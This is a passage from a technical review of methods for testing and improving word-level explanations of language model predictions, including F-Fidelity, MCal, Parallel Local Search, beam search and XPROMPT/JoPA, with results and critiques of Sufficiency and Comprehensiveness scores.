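Another way to keep test inputs similar to the training inputs is to limit how much the test removes. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a surrogate model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share. To score an explanation, it removes a random part of the selected tokens and never exceeds that share.

For example, with a limit of 10%, the test can remove at most 10 tokens from a text of 100. If an explanation selects 40 tokens and the test would normally remove half of them, it removes 10 instead of 20. The test chooses these 10 at random from the 40 and measures how often the model still predicts correctly.

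To check whether the score works, Zheng and colleagues took good explanations and replaced growing parts of them with noise. More noise makes an explanation worse, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset with GradCAM explanations, a perfect score would have a rank correlation of −1 with the noise ranking. F-Fidelity reached −0.60. ROAR had 0.99, so it ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. The plain test, which removes everything an explanation selects, had 0.81. Removing only a random part of the selection, without fine-tuning or a limit, gave 0.20.

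F-Fidelity made much less difference on text. When the classifier on SST-2 was an LSTM, an older type of network, the plain test already ranked the explanations correctly (−1.00), so F-Fidelity could not improve on it. Evidently, OOD inputs do not always spoil a comparison between explanations. However, this comparison was easy because the noise levels were 20 percentage points apart, and real methods may differ by much less.

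ROAR retrains on inputs that the explanation method has altered, so the pattern of gaps can itself reveal the label. F-Fidelity avoids this problem by training on random masks, which don't depend on the label. But it scores explanations with a surrogate, so it has the same drawback as EVAL-X.

### Correcting only the outputs

People who can see a model's outputs but not its weights cannot retrain it. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) present MCal, a method that corrects the model's output scores and leaves the model unchanged. It targets what they call missingness bias, a systematic shift towards certain labels when parts of the input are missing. In one of their examples, an image classifier shifts towards predicting "healthy" as they black out parts of a brain scan, even when the tumour remains visible.

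MCal replaces the model's list of raw label scores, z, with Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets. For a classifier with two labels, W and b contain only six numbers. MCal learns them from pairs of complete and masked inputs, so that the corrected prediction for the masked input matches the original prediction for the complete one as closely as possible. This fitting problem is convex, so standard training methods converge to the best correction of this form. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of missing features.

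In the one-word example of seeds A and B, with a balanced dictionary, a linear correction fitted to masked words would solve the problem by moving the probability of "positive" for MASK to 0.50 under both seeds. In longer texts, the seed may shift predictions for different texts in different directions, and applying the same linear correction to every text can't undo that.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, using Llama 3.1 8B for text. They measured bias by comparing how often the model predicts each label on masked and on complete inputs, with 0 meaning no difference. MCal often did better than retraining, but on brain scans retraining had the lowest bias of all the methods, at 0.00067. They conclude that the bias is often superficial and that correcting it doesn't require changes inside the model.

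The measure does not support so strong a conclusion, because it compares only overall label frequencies. A model could score perfectly while getting many individual masked inputs wrong, as long as the errors balanced out. The researchers also report better Sufficiency for LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans after the correction. But MCal trains the model's outputs on masked inputs to agree with its original predictions, which by itself tends to improve (lower) Sufficiency, so this result is not independent evidence of better explanations.

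Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, likewise found that models give systematically unreliable probabilities on the altered inputs that explanation methods use. Their method, ReCalX, also recalibrates the model. These corrections take little compute and don't change the model's weights, but the explanation describes the model together with its correction. An auditor who wants to know how the unmodified model responds, as Basu and Chakraborty do, would still have to test it without the correction.

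### Language models trained with gaps from the start

Most of these remedies concern classifiers, but most large language models learn by predicting the next token and have no MASK token. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead build masking into pretraining. They require explanations to use only interventions the model has trained on, which they call a training-supported intervention family, and cite the masked fine-tuning of 2024 as an example.

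Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. It learns to restore text in which a random share of tokens, from none to all, has been replaced by MASK. The developers argue that the model therefore learns to treat MASK as a signal for missing information, which ordinary language models lack. The model also routes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, so users can trace an output to topics as well as to input words.

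Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This suggests that training on randomly masked inputs is practical for models much larger than BERT. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, since the models also differ in their data and design.

The evidence that its word-level explanations are better is weaker. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines a token's importance as the change in output when MASK replaces it, but the system calculates importance with Integrated Gradients, which follows a path from MASK to the real word. The model trained only on the two ends of that path, so the blends in between are as unfamiliar to it as a zero vector is to BERT, although the developers describe the whole path as states the model trained on. The paper's four interpretability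 metrics all concern the concept layer, and none tests whether the highlighted input words are the ones that mattered.

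## Does searching for the best set of words give better explanations?

There are many ways to choose which five tokens of a text an explanation keeps. Hase and colleagues therefore treat finding an explanation as a search for the selection of the allowed size with the best Sufficiency or Comprehensiveness. A text of 25 tokens, about the average length in SNLI, has 53,130 possible selections of five and 5,200,300 of thirteen. A text of 280 tokens has about 10²³ possible selections of 14. Scoring each selection takes one run of the model, so checking them all is possible only for very short texts.

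LIME avoids this by scoring tokens separately and keeping the highest-scoring ones. But the highest-scoring tokens may not form the best set. If "superb" and "moving" provide the same information in the invented review, the best pair may combine one of them with a different word. A search can find such a pair because it tests whole sets.

### Parallel Local Search

The method that Hase and colleagues recommend, Parallel Local Search (PLS), works as follows:

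1. Choose ten selections at random, each with exactly the allowed number of tokens, and score them.
2. In each selection, swap one kept token for one hidden token at random. If any of the ten runs has already tried the result, continue swapping until a new selection comes up.
3. Run the model on the new selection. Move to it if its score is better, and otherwise stay with the current one.
4. Stop when each run has used 100 passes through the model, 1,000 in all, and return the best selection found.

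Suppose one run starts with "superb" and "drags", which give the review a confidence of 0.70 and a Sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Swapping "drags" for "moving" raises the confidence to 0.90 and lowers Sufficiency to 0.05, so the run keeps the swap. If the next swap lowers the confidence to 0.85, the run undoes it.

A run that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a selection that no single swap improves, even though a better one exists. Ten different starting points reduce that risk. Hase and colleagues also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse selection early on, but they preferred accepting only improvements.

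They compared PLS with random search and with three other searches:

- Ordered Search spends a quarter of its passes on LIME, then tries selections in order of their total LIME score.
- Taylor Search uses the model's gradients to predict which swap will help most.
- Gradient Search gives each token an adjustable number, draws selections according to those numbers, and improves the numbers by gradient descent.

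### The comparison on six datasets

The comparison used 500 test texts from each of six datasets and ten BERT models per condition, trained with different seeds. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per explanation. The table gives the results for models with Counterfactual Training (CT). Scores are multiplied by 100, and each cell lists LIME, random search and PLS in that order.

| Dataset | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
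|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.08 / 15.38 / 14.16 | 75.34 / 84.63 / 86.18 |
| BoolQ | −1.56 / −2.51 / −3.52 | 36.25 / 31.62 / 47.80 |
| Evidence Inference | −14.92 / −12.69 / −20.33 | 33.97 / 26.48 / 38.71 |
| FEVER | 0.39 / −1.24 / −3.66 | 22.06 / 18.84 / 24.07 |
| MultiRC | −5.90 / −5.97 / −9.77 | 28.57 / 22.19 / 26.96 |
| SST-2 | 5.92 / 2.70 / 2.68 | 45.75 / 48.98 / 49.25 |

PLS was the only method that consistently beat random search. On Sufficiency, Hase and colleagues report gains for CT models of up to 12.9 points over LIME and 7.6 over random search. For Standard models on SNLI, the lead over LIME was 21.65 points. The paper's abstract gives 5.4 points because it compares PLS with the second-best method. On Comprehensiveness, the largest gains were 20.8 points over LIME and 17 over random search, both for Standard models on BoolQ.

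Random search performed well. Excluding SST-2, it beat LIME on Sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons (five datasets, two kinds of training). The more elaborate searches did poorly. Gradient Search lost to random search in all 20 comparisons across both scores, and Taylor Search lost in 19.

On SST-2, the researchers used the 500 shortest texts so that they could check every possible selection. PLS matched the best Sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best Comprehensiveness. This was an easy test, because a text of ten tokens has only 252 selections of five, fewer than the 1,000 that PLS can try. Random search also came within about 0.3 points of the optimum. On long texts nobody knows the optimum, and PLS was still improving on FEVER when it reached its limit on passes.

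The paper's supplement repeats part of the comparison using RoBERTa, and PLS again did best. On SNLI, PLS scored 83.44 on Comprehensiveness, compared with 71.30 for LIME.

### When LIME does better

LIME beat PLS on Comprehensiveness for CT models on MultiRC, by 28.57 to 26.96. LIME also does better relative to PLS under a stricter definition of equal compute. In the main comparison, LIME used 1,000 passes to produce one ranking, which was used for the explanations at all four sparsity levels. PLS had to search again at each level, so it used 4,000 passes for every averaged score.

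The supplement therefore also gives each search 250 passes per level, 1,000 in total. Search methods then did significantly better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons, and LIME did better in eight. Most of the decline was in Comprehensiveness on long texts. On FEVER with Standard models, for example, PLS fell from 37.72 to 25.81, below both LIME (33.86) and random search (29.13). Splitting 250 passes among ten runs leaves 25 for each, which is probably too few to move far from a random start in a long document.

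Hase and colleagues conclude that LIME may be the best choice for someone who wants high Comprehensiveness at many sparsity levels with little compute. LIME was also faster than PLS for the same number of passes through the model. On their graphics card, explaining 500 Evidence Inference texts at one sparsity level took 2.5 hours with LIME and 5 hours (about 36 seconds per text) with PLS.

### The counting model

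PLS tries to optimise the same score that the researchers use to evaluate it, while LIME fits a linear model and is only scored afterwards. A good score for PLS therefore shows that its search works, but the words it selects explain the model better only if the score measures how good an explanation is.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that searching for the best set of words may not give better explanations. They trained a small network to decide which of two digits occurs more often in a sequence, and it was right more than 99% of the time. When the network correctly answers that a sequence has more 8s than 1s, an exact search for the smallest input that gives the same answer returns a single 8, because one 8 is more than no 1s. But the network could not have been so accurate without counting both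 digits.

The DiffMask paper uses the term "hindsight bias" for the mistake of concluding that a model ignored a token because the token can be dropped afterwards. DiffMask instead trains a small classifier to predict from the network's internal states which tokens are safe to mask. In a digit-counting task, the classifier could not rule out any digit using the first layer alone. With the next layer, it ruled out everything except the 8s and 1s, which is consistent with a network that first filters the digits and then counts them.

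Comprehensiveness does not solve the problem. It would favour removing several 8s, since that can reverse the answer, but removing a 1 only makes the answer "more 8s" more secure. Including the 1s in an explanation would therefore not improve either score, even though the network counts them.

In the supplement, Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault. If the best solution to an optimisation problem is unsatisfactory, the objective leaves out something people care about, and optimising it differently won't help. They add that De Cao and colleagues never formally define what it means for a model to "use" a token. With a definition, one could search for explanations that satisfy it.

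This is a fair defence of searching, but if it is right, an explanation can have an excellent Sufficiency score and still omit most of what the model used. This affects the paper's advice to optimise Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness with PLS once a model has had Counterfactual Training. The counting example doesn't depend on unfamiliar inputs, since a single 8 would be just as sufficient for a network trained on short sequences. The result can show which few words would have been enough, but finding everything the model took into account requires another objective.

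### Does the search overfit?

A search might also find sets of words that do well for reasons specific to one score or one model. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, tested this with a different search. They ask why anyone who accepts a score as the measure of quality would use a method that doesn't optimise it.

Their method ranks all the words in a text by beam search. It tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings, extends each with every remaining word, and repeats until the rankings are complete. The search maximizes Comprehensiveness minus Sufficiency, averaged over every possible explanation size. One search therefore covers all sizes, which PLS cannot do.

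On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, with a RoBERTa classifier, beam search reached a Comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a Sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME. It was also slightly faster, taking 4.37 seconds per text compared with LIME's 4.75. Keeping only one partial ranking at a time cut beam search's time to 0.38 seconds and still gave a Comprehensiveness of 0.717.

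Zhou and Shah then ran three kinds of check:

- **Other scores.** Beam search needed to remove the smallest share of words to change the predicted label, 25.2% against LIME's 28.1%. But removing only its top word changed the label in 25.0% of texts, slightly less often than for LIME (25.5%) or leave-one-out (26.4%).
- **Noise.** They shuffled the rankings by random amounts. If the high scores depended on a few fragile combinations of words, they should have collapsed. Comprehensiveness fell slightly faster for beam search than for other methods but remained the highest, so Zhou and Shah conclude that there is at most slight overfitting to the model.
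- **Planted cues.** They gave texts random labels and added or changed words to reveal the label, so that a model had to rely on those words. They then measured how many of the planted words came at the top of each ranking.

The last check is the most informative because it does not use the target score, and its results are mixed. When the cue was a single word, beam search and LIME both found every planted word. When the cue was a whole sentence added to texts with only one of the labels, beam search found 92% of its words and LIME 84%. When both labels had such sentences, beam search found 67% and LIME 72%. When the cue was a pattern of replaced words, such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other, beam search found 60% and SHAP 65%.

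Zhou and Shah suggest that deleting a cue does not turn a text into an example of the other label, so the score may miss what the cue does. The 1s in the counting model pose a similar problem. In these tests, a method that scored clearly higher on Comprehensiveness was not consistently better at finding words that the model was known to rely on.

They also removed words by deleting them, and they treated the OOD problem as a separate question that they did not address. Their noise check would not detect a model that responds oddly to most shortened texts. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper inflated scores even for random words, which shows that such behaviour can produce excellent scores.

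### Search when masked texts are familiar

Madsen and colleagues filled this gap by running beam search on models with masked fine-tuning. They compared nine ways of ranking tokens, including variants that distinguish words supporting the prediction from words opposing it. Beam search usually scored best. On SST-2 it scored 56.4, about five points more than leave-one-out. On the synthetic task where leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients almost tied, it beat both by less than one point.

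Leave-one-out occasionally beat beam search, even though beam search optimises the study's own measure of faithfulness. Madsen and colleagues explain that beam search only approximates the best ranking, because it discards partial rankings that might have turned out well. A method that needs less computation can therefore do nearly as well as beam search.

In the 2021 comparison, search still beat LIME in most cases after Counterfactual Training (CT), so unfamiliar inputs can't explain all of its lead, though they may explain some. On Comprehensiveness, PLS led LIME by less for CT models than for Standard models on five of the six datasets. On BoolQ, the lead fell from 20.76 to 11.55 points. The lead would shrink if PLS had been finding accidental responses to OOD inputs, but it would also shrink if Comprehensiveness scores fell in general.

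### Search for language models that write text

For a model that writes text, explaining a response means finding which parts of the prompt led to it. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024; later version published as *JoPA*, 2025) does this with a search much like PLS. It searches for the few prompt tokens whose removal most reduces the probability of the original response, which amounts to optimising Comprehensiveness. The search starts from the tokens with the largest gradients, swaps one token at a time, and keeps only swaps that reduce the probability further.

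In their example prompt, "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", the model can infer "doctor" from "patient" and vice versa, so a method that removes one token at a time may rank "his" highest.

Chang and colleagues tested two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. On news prompts, removing the three tokens that the search selected reduced the probability of Llama 2's original response to 60% of its former value. The probability fell only to 91% with tokens selected by Captum, a software library that here removed one token at a time, and to 94% with random tokens. The search took about 15 seconds per prompt, and Captum took about 20 to 30 minutes.

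The random baseline removed one random set of tokens, so it was much weaker than the random search that did so well in 2021. The comparison also left out LIME. Chang and colleagues did not train the models on masked prompts, so the OOD objection applies to their scores too.

Longer prompts make the search harder, and newer methods reduce the number of model runs. *TracLLM* (2025) divides a long context into groups of passages, scores each group as a whole and narrows the search to the groups that contribute most. It can be used to find the passages that made a model produce an attacker's chosen output. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the model's responses so far to choose which parts to remove next. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses removals to learn how much weight to give each of a model's attention components,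 then calculates importance from attention alone, without a new search for each response. The results are about as good as those from many removals and take much less computation.

Methods that score tokens or passages individually remain in use. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025) extends LIME and SHAP to summaries and answers. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool with two gradient methods and leave-one-out. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) lists JoPA among the leading methods for language models but uses AttnLRP, which traces an output back through the network. The choice of method also depends on access to the model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* notes that commercial services do not expose gradients or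 attention weights. JoPA needs gradients, whereas PLS needs only the model's confidence.

Researchers also still use Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness to test explanations that were not produced by a search. *SAE-Audit* (2026) applies them to predictions about clinical trials, and compares the passages each explanation cites with an equal number of random passages of the same length.

Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can unexpectedly change a large language model's output, and that the output can vary between runs on the same prompt. This adds a difficulty for searches in particular, because a search that accepts every improvement could select that comma, or keep a set of words that scored well on one run only by chance.
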